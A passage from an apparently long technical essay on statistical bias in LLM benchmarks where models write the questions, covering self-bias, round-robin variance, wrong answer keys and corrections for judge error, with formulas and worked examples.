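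The translation experiment is also limited as evidence about question sets because it has no answer key. The largest cause of bias in Yuan and colleagues' study is therefore absent, and the grades are judgements of quality. With only three models, the rivals' self-bias also distorts the comparison. If GPT-4.1's test favours GPT-4.1, it lowers Gemini's relative standing, which makes Gemini's rating of itself look more biased than it is.

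In another experiment, when a model had to supply a reference translation along with each text, it wrote texts that were easier for it to translate. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7. This finding probably does apply to question writing, where a model that must supply an answer key with each question will tend to ask about things it knows.

### Evidence from model families

Developers often have one model write the questions and then test related models on them. This may have biased an experiment in *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can find and solve problems unprompted. GPT-5's retrieval score was 0.951 on data from GPT-5-mini, 0.882 on data from GPT-4.1, and 0.564 on data from Claude Sonnet 4. But the experiment tested only GPT-5, so Claude's data may simply be harder for every model. The experiment was also small, with 53 samples per writer. GPT-5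 fully solved 30.2% of GPT-5-mini's samples and 26.4% of Claude's, a difference of two samples.

Larger experiments with several tested models mostly find that models have no general advantage on questions written by a model from their own family. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used 560 questions from each of three writers. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 53.6% on questions from Gemini, which belongs to the same family, and averaged 47.9% on the other two sets. But the average model also scored about 3 points higher on Gemini's questions, so only about half of Gemma's 6-point gain could come from the family relationship. In a regression that controlled for the difficulty of each question, no family had a significant advantage.

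A model family can also lead on a benchmark it helped write because its models are good. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the families that helped write the benchmark scored 5.9 points higher than the rest. They had no additional advantage on the model-generated tasks, so the lead isn't evidence of self-bias. *ProMQA* (2024), which asks about recordings of people carrying out procedures, also found no sign that models do better on their own questions. The question writers worked from text only, while the tested models also had to use video, which may have removed any benefit of familiarity.

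An average near zero can hide large effects in individual models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that involve external software tools. The difference between a model's score on tasks generated by its own model family and its score on other tasks averaged 0.5 points, but ranged from +28.2 for GPT-5.4-mini to −19.0 for MiniMax-M3. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, which raised its overall score to 50.3%. Without its family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-place model. These differences are not adjusted for task difficulty, so some of the spread may reflect how hard each family's tasks are for every model.

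### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Self-bias can also be negative. Developers who want a hard test often keep the questions that a particular model got wrong, which lowers that model's score more than other models' scores.

The size of the penalty follows from the variance of a single answer, σ². If a model's overall accuracy is p, and the evaluator keeps only the questions it failed once, its expected accuracy on a second attempt is

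σ² / (1 − p)

In Miller's example, where a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1/2 and σ² is 1/6. If retested on the questions it had failed, the model would score 33%. A second model of equal ability, whose chances of success correlate with the first's at 0.5, would score 42% on the same questions. The 8-point gap comes entirely from selecting questions that the first model failed. The formula gives 0% for a perfectly consistent model, which would fail all of its failed questions again.

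*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports signs of such a penalty in datasets designed to defeat a particular model. Current benchmarks use similar filters. In *SOMA* (2026), a test of video understanding, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the questions and was also tested on them. Before testing, the developers removed every question that Gemini and at least one of three other models could answer without the video. This is a reasonable guard against guessing, but it removes questions that Gemini can guess and may leave ones that a model outside the filter can guess.

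Failure on a related task has a much weaker effect. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, asked six models for stories set in different parts of India, and people who knew the regions marked the cultural errors. GPT-4.1 turned the errors into questions, which other people checked and corrected. One model's story, for example, put a statue of Paona Brajabashi in the wrong place, so a question asks where in Manipur the statue stands. The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the whole bank with its accuracy on questions from its own errors:

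| Tested model | English, all questions | English, own errors | Indian languages, all questions | Indian languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |

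On average, the models scored only 0.6 points lower on questions made from their own errors in English and 0.3 points lower in the Indian languages. Evidently, they can often answer correctly about a fact that they got wrong in a story. The 568 English questions come from six models, so each model's own subset averages about 95 questions and has a margin of error of around 8 points. Only Gemini's drop in English is that large. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that questions made from stronger models' errors are harder. This is plausible, but testing it would require every model's score on every subset.

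The table also shows why models should answer the same questions. Gemini leads on the whole English bank, but if each model answered only questions from its own errors, Llama would lead by almost 9 points.

Asking a model for hard questions differs from selecting questions it has failed. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) told each model to write a multiple-choice question it would probably get wrong and supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and predicted that it might say Berlin. The task is awkward because a model that can supply the answer while writing the question will usually know it later too. But the models also judged difficulty poorly when the questions came from elsewhere. Each model had to rank groups of four exam questions, shown with their answers,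 by how hard it would find them. The larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs within a group correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models sometimes fail many of their own questions. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, had eleven older models write about 1,000 two-option items each in the style of a test of everyday cause and effect. When the models later answered their own items, they chose the option they had marked as correct between 50% and 86% of the time. Ten of the eleven did worse than on the original human-written test. However, most of the items were bad, and people confirmed the marked answer on only 10% to 46% of them. Other models might have done even worse on these items, so the result doesn't establish a negative self-bias.

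Llama 2 70B, the best of the eleven, shows the opposite problem. It agreed with its own key on 86% of its items, but people confirmed the key's answer on only 46%. It therefore got a point on at least 40% of its items for an answer that people didn't confirm.

### Excluding, mixing and rewriting

The obvious remedy, leaving out a model's own questions when scoring it, would make things worse in the invented table at the start of this section. A would average 69% on the questions from B and C, and B would average 71% on those from A and C. B, the weaker model, would lead by two points because A answered B's hard questions while B answered A's easy ones.

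Exclusion works if the evaluator compares two models only on questions that neither wrote, or uses a regression that accounts for how hard each question is. In the invented table, C's questions alone give the correct lead of 4 points. Each comparison then has a smaller sample.

Evaluations may also need to exclude other models from the same family. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge favoured texts from two other GPT models about as much as its own. This is evidence about grading rather than question-writing, and removing GPT models' grades of one another left the ranking unchanged. But if models in a family share tastes, they may also share habits in writing questions.

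Mixing questions from several writers is simpler, and every model still answers the same questions. By the dilution formula, mixing leaves each question as biased as before but balances the gains among the writers. Yuan and colleagues give more weight to a writer's questions the better the scores on them correlate with scores on the whole mixture. This needs no human-written test, but with three writers it barely improved on equal weights, and it would give more weight to a group of writers that all made the same mistake.

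Having other models rewrite the questions addresses style, the smallest of the three causes. When Yuan and colleagues had the question-writing models reword one another's questions, self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, but didn't fall in commonsense reasoning. The rewriter can also add its own bias. *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (2025) found that when a model rephrases questions, they drift towards its own strengths. Rewording also doesn't change the chosen fact or the answer key. If the original model asked when the Suez Canal opened and recorded 1859 instead of 1869, the reworded question keeps the wrong answer.

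Correcting the answer keys ought to help most, but only if the method finds the errors. Yuan and colleagues showed each question-writing model the other models' answers and reasoning and let it revise its key. Self-bias fell by 27% in language understanding but by only 8% in mathematics, where the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2% and most of the wrong ones remained. Rewording, revised keys and a shared list of topics together cut self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Adding a simple mixture of question writers lowered it to 0.022.

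### Errors that different models share

Even when the model writing the questions and the model answering them come from different developers, their mistakes may not be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

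Some of this agreement has causes other than shared training. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and unrelated models would also tend to choose them. If the benchmark's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will also be counted as agreeing on an error.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other traits. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for evaluators, who usually want a capable model to write the questions for testing other capable models.

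Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring all the others. Scores rose for models less accurate than the key model, because they got credit for sharing its errors, and models from the same company often gained the most. Models more accurate than the key model scored too low, because they lost points wherever they were right and the key was wrong. A model that writes the answer key can therefore understate the lead of the best models even if it isn't one of the models being tested.

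Self-bias measures how a model does relative to others, so it can't capture a gain they all share. If all seven of Yuan and colleagues' question-writing models put the same wrong date for the Suez Canal in their answer keys and later chose it again, every score would rise but their relative performance would stay much the same. An automatic check of the keys can also miss such an error. o3-mini, which estimated that 87.7% of the keys were correct, would have passed any wrong key that matched its own mistake.

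## Variance when the tested models are also the question-writers

When the models taking a test also wrote it, their average score can be more or less precise than it would be with separate question-writers. It is less precise if the models that answer best also write the easiest questions, and more precise if they write the hardest. If a model's skill at answering is unrelated to how easy its questions are, the precision is almost the same as with separate question-writers.

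This applies when readers take an average over several models, such as "current models score 71% on canal history", as a claim about such models in general.

### Four effects in one table

In a round-robin design, each of M models writes the same number of questions, and every model answers all of them. Suppose five models write 600 questions each about canal history. The results fill a table with a row for each answering model and a column for each question-writer. Each of the 25 accuracies is a sum:

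accuracy of model i on questions from model j = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ + (dᵢ if i = j) + sampling error

Here μ is the average over all the models that could have taken part. The other terms, in percentage points, are:

- aᵢ, answering skill: how far model i scores above the average model, whoever wrote the questions;
- bⱼ, easiness: how much higher models score on model j's questions than on the average writer's;
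- gᵢⱼ, pairing: anything particular to this answerer and this writer, for example that model i knows a lot about the Dutch canals that model j likes to ask about;
- dᵢ, the own-question effect: what model i gains or loses by answering questions it wrote.

Psychologists have long analyzed tables like this. David Kenny and colleagues developed the social relations model for groups in which everyone rates everyone else, say for likeability. Ann's rating of Ben depends on how generously Ann rates people in general (the actor effect), how likeable people in general find Ben (the partner effect), and how Ann regards Ben in particular, beyond those two tendencies (the relationship effect). The model also estimates whether people who like others tend to be liked themselves. The equivalent in a round-robin evaluation is the covariance between a model's answering skill and the easiness of the questions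 it writes, which determines whether using the same models in both roles helps or hurts.

### The variance of the overall average

Each model's skill appears in every cell of its row, which is M of the M² cells, and its easiness appears in every cell of its column. The average of the whole table is therefore

μ + (1/M) × Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ) + smaller terms

so each model contributes one combined quantity, its skill plus its easiness. If the models are independent draws from a larger population, the leading part of the variance is

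Var ≈ (σ_a² + σ_b² + 2σ_ab) / M

where σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of skill and easiness, and σ_ab is their covariance. If M models answered questions from M different models, skill and easiness would come from separate draws and the covariance term would be missing. Sharing the roles adds 2σ_ab/M, which can be positive or negative. When it is negative, a lucky draw of strong models also brings harder questions, and the two partly cancel.

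In an invented case, skill has a standard deviation of 6 points and easiness one of 4:

| Correlation between skill and easiness | Standard error, 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.4 points | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| +0.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Drawing 3,000 independent questions adds a standard error of at most 0.9 points. With five models, adding more questions, however many, would not change the figures in the second column.

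Using five question-writers still gives a smaller standard error than using one. If a single outside model wrote all the questions for the same five answerers, the variance would be 36/5 + 16, for a standard error of 4.8 points. The round-robin's standard error is lower even at a correlation of +1, where it is 4.5 points.

The smaller terms rarely change the result much. For example, independent pairing effects with a standard deviation of 5 points would add 25/M² to the variance, raising the 3.2 to 3.4.

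### Comparing the models with one another

When all the models answer the same questions, the easiness of the questions cancels out of comparisons between models. A model's advantage on its own questions would cancel only if every model gained equally, and the measured gains differ from model to model. If M models write equal shares of the test, a gain of d points on a model's own questions raises its overall score by d/M. If model A gains 10 points on its own questions and model B gains 2, a test written by five models overstates A's lead over B by 1.6 points.

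Many evaluations score each model only on questions written by other models. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models write multiple-choice questions about indirect and playful Chinese online comments. Human annotators discarded or repaired the faulty questions, and all eight models answered the remaining 4,735. The main metric, "leave-writer-out" accuracy, is a model's accuracy on questions from the other seven.

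This removes dᵢ, but a model that writes hard questions doesn't have to answer them, which is the usual drawback of exclusion. Its score shifts by −bᵢ/(M − 1) from what it would be if it also answered equally hard questions from someone else. With five models, a writer whose questions are 5 points harder than average gains 1.25 points and one whose questions are 5 points easier loses 1.25, so the gap between the two is off by 2.5 points.

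The social relations model corrects for this by using the column as well as the row. Let Rᵢ be how far model i's accuracy on the others' questions lies above the average, and Cᵢ how far the others' accuracy on model i's questions lies above it. Then

estimated skill = (M − 1)² / (M(M − 2)) × (Rᵢ + Cᵢ/(M − 1))

If a model's questions are hard, Cᵢ is negative and lowers the estimate by the right amount. The correction matters most when there are few models and their questions differ widely in difficulty.

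### Leaving out one model at a time

To estimate the standard error of the overall average, an evaluator can remove one model from the table, both its row and its column, and recompute the average. Repeating this for every model gives M averages, and the standard error is

SE = √( (M − 1)/M × Σ(average without model i − mean of these averages)² )

A model's row as answerer and its column as question-writer have to be removed together. Removing only the row would show how much the average depends on the choice of answerers, and removing only the column would show how much it depends on the choice of writers, but neither would show the combined effect of losing a strong answerer and the hard questions it wrote.

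In this invented example, the overall average is 71% and there are no pairing effects, own-question effects or sampling error:

| Model | Skill | Easiness | Sum | Average without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −5 | +3 | 70.25% |
| B | +3 | +2 | +5 | 69.75% |
| C | 0 | −3 | −3 | 71.75% |
| D | −4 | +1 | −3 | 71.75% |
| E | −7 | +5 | −2 | 71.50% |

The formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Estimating the two variances separately and ignoring the covariance would give 3.2 points, because the best answerers in this group mostly wrote the harder questions.

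Five models give a poor estimate of the standard error, however many questions they write. The calculation uses five sums, just as the spread between five outside writers uses five scores, so the multiplier for a 95% margin is again 2.78 and the margin is ±4.6 points. The true standard error could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The correlation between skill and easiness is even less certain. With five models, an observed correlation must be above 0.88 or below −0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, a sample of five would show a positive one about 16% of the time, even if every model's skill and easiness were measured perfectly.

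### When only these models matter

A company choosing between five models may have no interest in any others. Each model's skill and easiness are then fixed, so the whole (σ_a² + σ_b² + 2σ_ab)/M term, including the covariance, drops out of the variance of the average. The remaining error comes from drawing questions and answers, and is at most 0.9 points with 3,000 independent questions.

The own-question effects remain, now as part of what the average measures, because the group's average on its own questions includes whatever each model gains by answering questions it wrote. The company seldom wants that average, since its users will ask the questions. If it wants to compare the five models on questions from any competent writer, the models are fixed as answerers but are still a sample of the possible writers.

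### League of LLMs

In *LLM-Crowdsourced*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a mutual evaluation that they later renamed League of LLMs. Its eight models include GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each run, every model writes one mathematics question and one programming question, with reference answers. The other seven models answer them, and the models then grade one another's answers but never their own. Five runs give 40 questions per subject. At least three people checked each question and found none unsolvable or inconsistent.

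In mathematics, the judges rank the answers, and each answer earns 0 to 6 points depending on its rank. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviations of the models' scores across the five runs ranged from 3.3 to 10.8 points. Such large variation is unsurprising because each model answers only seven questions per run.

The average over five runs is steadier, with a standard error of between 1.5 and 4.8 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least stable model, the 95% margin is about ±13 points, whereas the published margin is equivalent to about ±3. The published margin was presumably calculated as if the 245 grades that Claude received were independent, although they concern only 35 questions. The paper's count of 24 significantly different pairs of models out of 28 in mathematics is therefore probably too high.

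These standard deviations also don't test the variance formula. The same eight models took part in every run, so the runs differ only in their questions, answers and grades. Because the judges assign ranks, the average over all eight models would stay at about 57 points even if every model got twice as many problems right.

Guo and colleagues cite a "top-k consistency" of 70.7% for the top four models in mathematics as evidence that runs agree. They define this measure as the overlap between the sets of top-ranked models. Two random sets of four out of eight would overlap by 50% on average, so 70.7% would be moderate agreement at best.

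The 70.7% figure may not compare runs. Five runs make ten pairs, and each pair shares a whole number of the four models, so the average would have to be a multiple of 2.5%, which 70.7% is not. The figure may instead measure agreement between judges of the same question. The published overlap for the top six, 84.0%, fits this explanation, because judges who skip their own answers would overlap by 83.9% however they ranked the answers. If 70.7% also measures agreement between judges, random rankings would give about 56%, and the paper doesn't directly measure how well the rankings from different runs agree.

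### Evidence on the covariance

Mutual examination goes back at least to *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), in which four models each asked the other three 100 questions. In some mutual evaluations, the models grade one another but don't write the questions. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has six models rank one another's answers to common questions, so question easiness doesn't vary with the participant. None of these studies reports the covariance between answering skill and question easiness.

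Guo and colleagues compared eight models as both writers and solvers of programming questions. o3-mini did well on the other models' questions but wrote some of the easiest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles. The researchers conclude that strong solvers don't necessarily write hard questions, but they report no correlation coefficient, and one calculated from eight models would be very uncertain.

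Two larger studies take their format from a 1535 mathematical duel in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. This is an extreme case of negative covariance, because the better solver wrote the harder problems. The average success rate was 50% even though the two men's scores were far apart.

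In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 model configurations each wrote 30 problems and attempted everyone else's. A verifier based on GPT-5.4 removed 11 of the 570 problems as ill-posed. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer depends only on the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. Estimating ability and difficulty together also adjusts for the participants not facing their own problems. Each participant gets a solving rating and an authoring rating, which is essentially the average difficulty of the problems it wrote.

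The paper calls solving problems and writing hard ones "partially decoupled" abilities but doesn't give a correlation. The correlation calculated from the published ratings is +0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, so better solvers tended to write harder problems. Two large exceptions were Grok 4.20, which was among the better solvers but wrote the easiest problems, and Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, which was the worst solver but wrote problems of average difficulty.

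Applied to the ratings, the variance formula implies that having the tested models write the questions cuts the variance of the overall average by about 55%, and its standard error by about a third, compared with using separate writers. These reductions apply to ratings and would differ somewhat for accuracies. The interval for the correlation is also too narrow, because four of the models took part twice, at high and low reasoning effort.

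*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) found an even stronger link. It ran 918 duels between 18 models. Each duel had 14 rounds, in which one model wrote a programming puzzle and the other tried to solve it. Models' win rates as solver and as writer had a rank correlation of 0.81. But a writer wins only if it supplies a working solution and its opponent fails. In 28% of rounds the writer's own solution was wrong, so a model can do badly as a writer even if its valid puzzles are hard. The correlation therefore overstates how closely a model's solving skill tracks the difficulty of the puzzles it writes.

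The same study suggests that pairing effects are fairly small. Three models, two of which had not taken part in the duels, attempted the puzzles from every duel. Ranking the writers by the three models' average failure rate on each writer's puzzles gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often they had defeated their opponents (rank correlation 0.99). Models also had no measurable advantage on puzzles written by models from their own laboratory.

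In both studies, the prompts or the scoring encouraged models to write hard problems, so strong models had an incentive to use their ability. A model asked to turn an encyclopedia article into questions has no such incentive. Weak models may also write more ambiguous questions and put more wrong answers in the answer key, which lowers every model's score on those questions. Better answerers would then write easier questions, making the covariance positive. MathDuels removes most of these flawed questions, and The Token Games counts a wrong solution against its writer, so neither can show how strong this effect is.

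The table from Hong and colleagues, with eight writers and eight answerers, is a poor basis for estimating a covariance because it contains too many ties to explain easily by chance. Four of its eight models have an accuracy of exactly 88.65% on GPT-5.5's questions, and three have exactly 95.85% on Qwen's. For ordinary generated knowledge questions, even the sign of the covariance remains unknown, so an evaluator planning a round-robin test of this kind shouldn't count on a negative correlation to reduce the standard errors.

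## Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Wrong answer keys are the main cause of self-bias, but they also distort the scores of models that wrote none of the questions.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a share e of the keys are wrong, and the tested model gets a share p of the soundly keyed questions right. On the wrongly keyed ones it scores a point only by giving the same wrong answer as the key, which it does at a rate r. Then

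observed accuracy = p(1 − e) + e × r

In a hypothetical test, 12% of the answer keys are wrong, and models A and B both get 80% of the correctly keyed questions right. A's errors are unrelated to the question-writer's. A is wrong on a fifth of all questions, and its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, so it matches a wrong key about 7% of the time. It scores 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.07 × 0.12, or 71.2%. B tends to repeat the question-writer's errors, perhaps because it wrote the questions, and matches a wrong key 60% of the time, so it scores 77.6%. Adding questions would make the estimate of this 6.4-point gap more precise but wouldn't close the gap.

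B scores 6.4 points higher than A but is the weaker model. A's true accuracy is 80% across all the questions, including the wrongly keyed ones. B gets at least 60% of the wrongly keyed questions wrong, so its true accuracy is at most 75.2%, at least 4.8 points below A's.

A model that makes no mistakes would score only 88% on this test. To score higher, a model has to repeat some of the key's errors. A model that scores 93% must have given the keyed answer on at least 42% of the wrongly keyed questions. On a test that current models have nearly saturated, the ranking of the top models may therefore reflect agreement with wrong keys.

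Wrong keys don't change the expected score of a model that guesses at random. It picks the option marked correct a quarter of the time, whether or not that option is right, so it still scores 25% on average. A score above chance is still evidence of something other than blind guessing, though part of B's margin above chance comes from a mistake it shares with the key.

### How many keys are wrong

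Yuan and colleagues had o3-mini check the answer keys that their seven question-writers produced in mathematics. The last column of this table isn't from the paper. It applies the formula to model A, with p at 80% and r at 7%:

| Question-writer | Keys that o3-mini judged correct | Expected score of model A |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.0% | 72.7% |
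| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 85.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 83.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 81.9% | 66.8% |

On average, about 12% of the keys were wrong. Model A's score varies by 8 points across the writers, with a standard deviation of 3 points, even though the calculation holds the model's knowledge and the difficulty of the questions constant. So wrong keys alone could account for much of the variation between question-writers.

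These error rates may be too high for a current evaluation, since the models that wrote the questions date from 2024 and early 2025. The rates may also be too low, because o3-mini can make the same mistakes as those models. A larger model is not always a safer choice. GPT-4o mini's keys were slightly better than GPT-4o's, perhaps because it asked easier questions.

The value of r is harder to estimate. The 7% for model A is probably too low for a real model. Questions that the writer got wrong tend to be hard, so other models will often miss them too, and models that miss the same question tend to choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues found that this happened 60% of the time on their four-option leaderboard, and 97% of the time for two Llama models, one of which is based on the other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose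 the same wrong option 87% of the time. If a model misses half of the wrongly keyed questions and its wrong answers match the key 60% of the time, r is 0.3. If they match 87% of the time, r is 0.44.

The Colombian results also suggest that a vote among models is a poor way to correct answer keys. The majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted it.

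### Correcting a score with hand-checked questions

To estimate how many keys are wrong, people have to check some of them. If they check a random sample of 200 questions and find 24 wrong keys, the estimated error rate is 12%. Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 points, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%.

The evaluator could then solve the formula for p:

p = (observed accuracy − e × r) / (1 − e)

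An error in e causes an error in p that is (p − r)/(1 − e) times as large. For model A this factor is 0.83, so the 2.3-point error in e becomes a 1.9-point error in p. The random draw of 3,000 test questions adds only 0.9 points. The evaluator must also estimate r from just 24 questions.

It is simpler to skip e and r and rescore the tested model's answers on the checked questions:

corrected accuracy = accuracy on all questions with the original keys + average of (right score − original score) on the checked questions

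Of the 24 wrongly keyed questions, model A would typically have answered 19 correctly and lost points for them, and given the key's wrong answer on 2 and gained points for them. Correcting for this adds (19 − 2)/200, or 8.5 points, to its score, raising it from 71.2% to 79.7%. The same correction would lower model B's score.

This is an instance of prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Here the "predictions" are the scores from the original keys. The method requires no assumption about how the question-writer errs, but the checked questions must be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and the checkers must find the right answers. Checking only the questions where models' answers disagree with the key is a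 good way to find errors, but it biases the correction because those keys are wrong more often than others.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the unchecked questions a weight λ:

corrected accuracy = accuracy on the checked questions with right keys + λ × (accuracy on the unchecked questions − accuracy on the checked questions, both with the original keys)

With λ = 1 this is essentially the simple version. With λ = 0 it ignores the unchecked questions. The best value depends on how closely the original scores track the right ones, and for model A with 200 checks it is about 0.6. These are the 95% margins calculated for model A, whose true accuracy is 80%, assuming that all the questions are independent:

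| Method | 3,000 unchecked, 200 checked | 30,000 unchecked, 200 checked | 3,000 unchecked, 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original keys, no correction (8.8 points too low) | ±1.6 points | ±0.5 | ±1.6 |
| Checked questions only | ±5.5 | ±5.5 | ±2.5 |
| Simple correction (λ = 1) | ±4.6 | ±4.3 | ±2.5 |
| Correction with the best λ | ±3.9 | ±3.7 | ±1.9 |

Generating ten times as many questions barely narrows the corrected figure's margin of error, while checking five times as many halves it. With the best λ, the 3,000 unchecked and 200 checked questions together give about the same precision as 410 checked questions alone. An evaluator who can check more questions should therefore do so before generating more.

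### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge that accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones creates the same problem, because again some recorded scores differ from the right ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected score is

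θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% would turn a true accuracy of 50% into 60%, and a true accuracy of 95% into 87%. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded answers, using the human-graded answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. Except at a few values of the true accuracy, the ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it. The interval around the corrected score, which allows for the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

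This correction assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same in the human-graded sample and in the test. The share of right answers can differ between the sample and the test, so people could grade a sample once and reuse it for later tests. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a human-graded random sample from the test itself.

That flexibility comes with a wider interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Lee and colleagues' method. For model A with 200 checks, their method gives a margin of ±5.4 points, barely narrower than the ±5.5 from the checked questions alone.

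With a weak judge, the method can do worse than human grading alone. Their result implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help, even in the most favourable case, where test answers are unlimited and the tested model's true accuracy is 50%. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the judge must be right 89% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition for the correction to help. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

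In large samples, PPI++ is no worse than human grading alone, because it can set λ close to zero. But it helps little when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with human ones. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters on 68% of chatbot comparisons, and its verdicts correlated with theirs at only 0.18. At that correlation, an estimate from 200 human verdicts and unlimited GPT-5.2 verdicts would be about as precise as one from 207 human verdicts alone.

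### Reusing one correction for several models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how estimating a judge's error rates once and applying them to every tested model can fail. Evaluators may want to do this because checking a separate sample of answers for each model takes a lot of work. The correction for judge errors divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, called Youden's J, which is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Dividing by a small J magnifies any difference between the shared error rates and the judge's actual rates on a given model's answers.

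On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same correction for both models can rank the worse one higher. This happened in Fiedler's case study, where the interval also excluded the true order. In simulations with a poor judge and a difference of 0.3 in J between the models, the shared correction produced a larger error than no correction.

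The same danger arises when one of the tested models wrote the keys. For model A, the original keys have a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 95.8%. Correcting B's score with these rates would raise it from 78% to 88%, although B's true accuracy is at most 75.2%. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference. People can check one sample of keys for all the models, but the evaluator has to rescore each model's answers separately.

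### The limit with one judge

Many open-ended questions have no single right answer, so the judge scores the quality of the response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how well such scores separate the tested systems. In the study, 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) answered questions from the public benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A slightly different group of systems answered a fourth set of questions, which Anand had selected because they separated systems well. Each of nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

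When all systems face the same questions and judges, the error variance of a system's average score is

σ²_sq/n_q + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sqj/(n_q n_j) + σ²_e/(n_q n_j n_r)

where n_q is the number of questions, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of repeats. The first term covers questions that happen to suit a system. The second, σ²_sj/n_j, covers judges that favour a system more than other judges do. A judge's general severity isn't in the formula, because it affects all systems equally and cancels when they are compared.

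The second term doesn't contain the number of questions. If σ²_s is the variance of true differences between systems, the reliability of the scores is σ²_s divided by the sum of σ²_s and the error variance. With one judge and unlimited questions it rises to

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

and no further. How low this ceiling is depends on which judges the evaluator might have used. Anand's nine included a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge that ran through a different provider. The other six were current models:

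| Question set | One-judge ceiling, all nine | One-judge ceiling, current six | Judges needed for 0.8, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8, current six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
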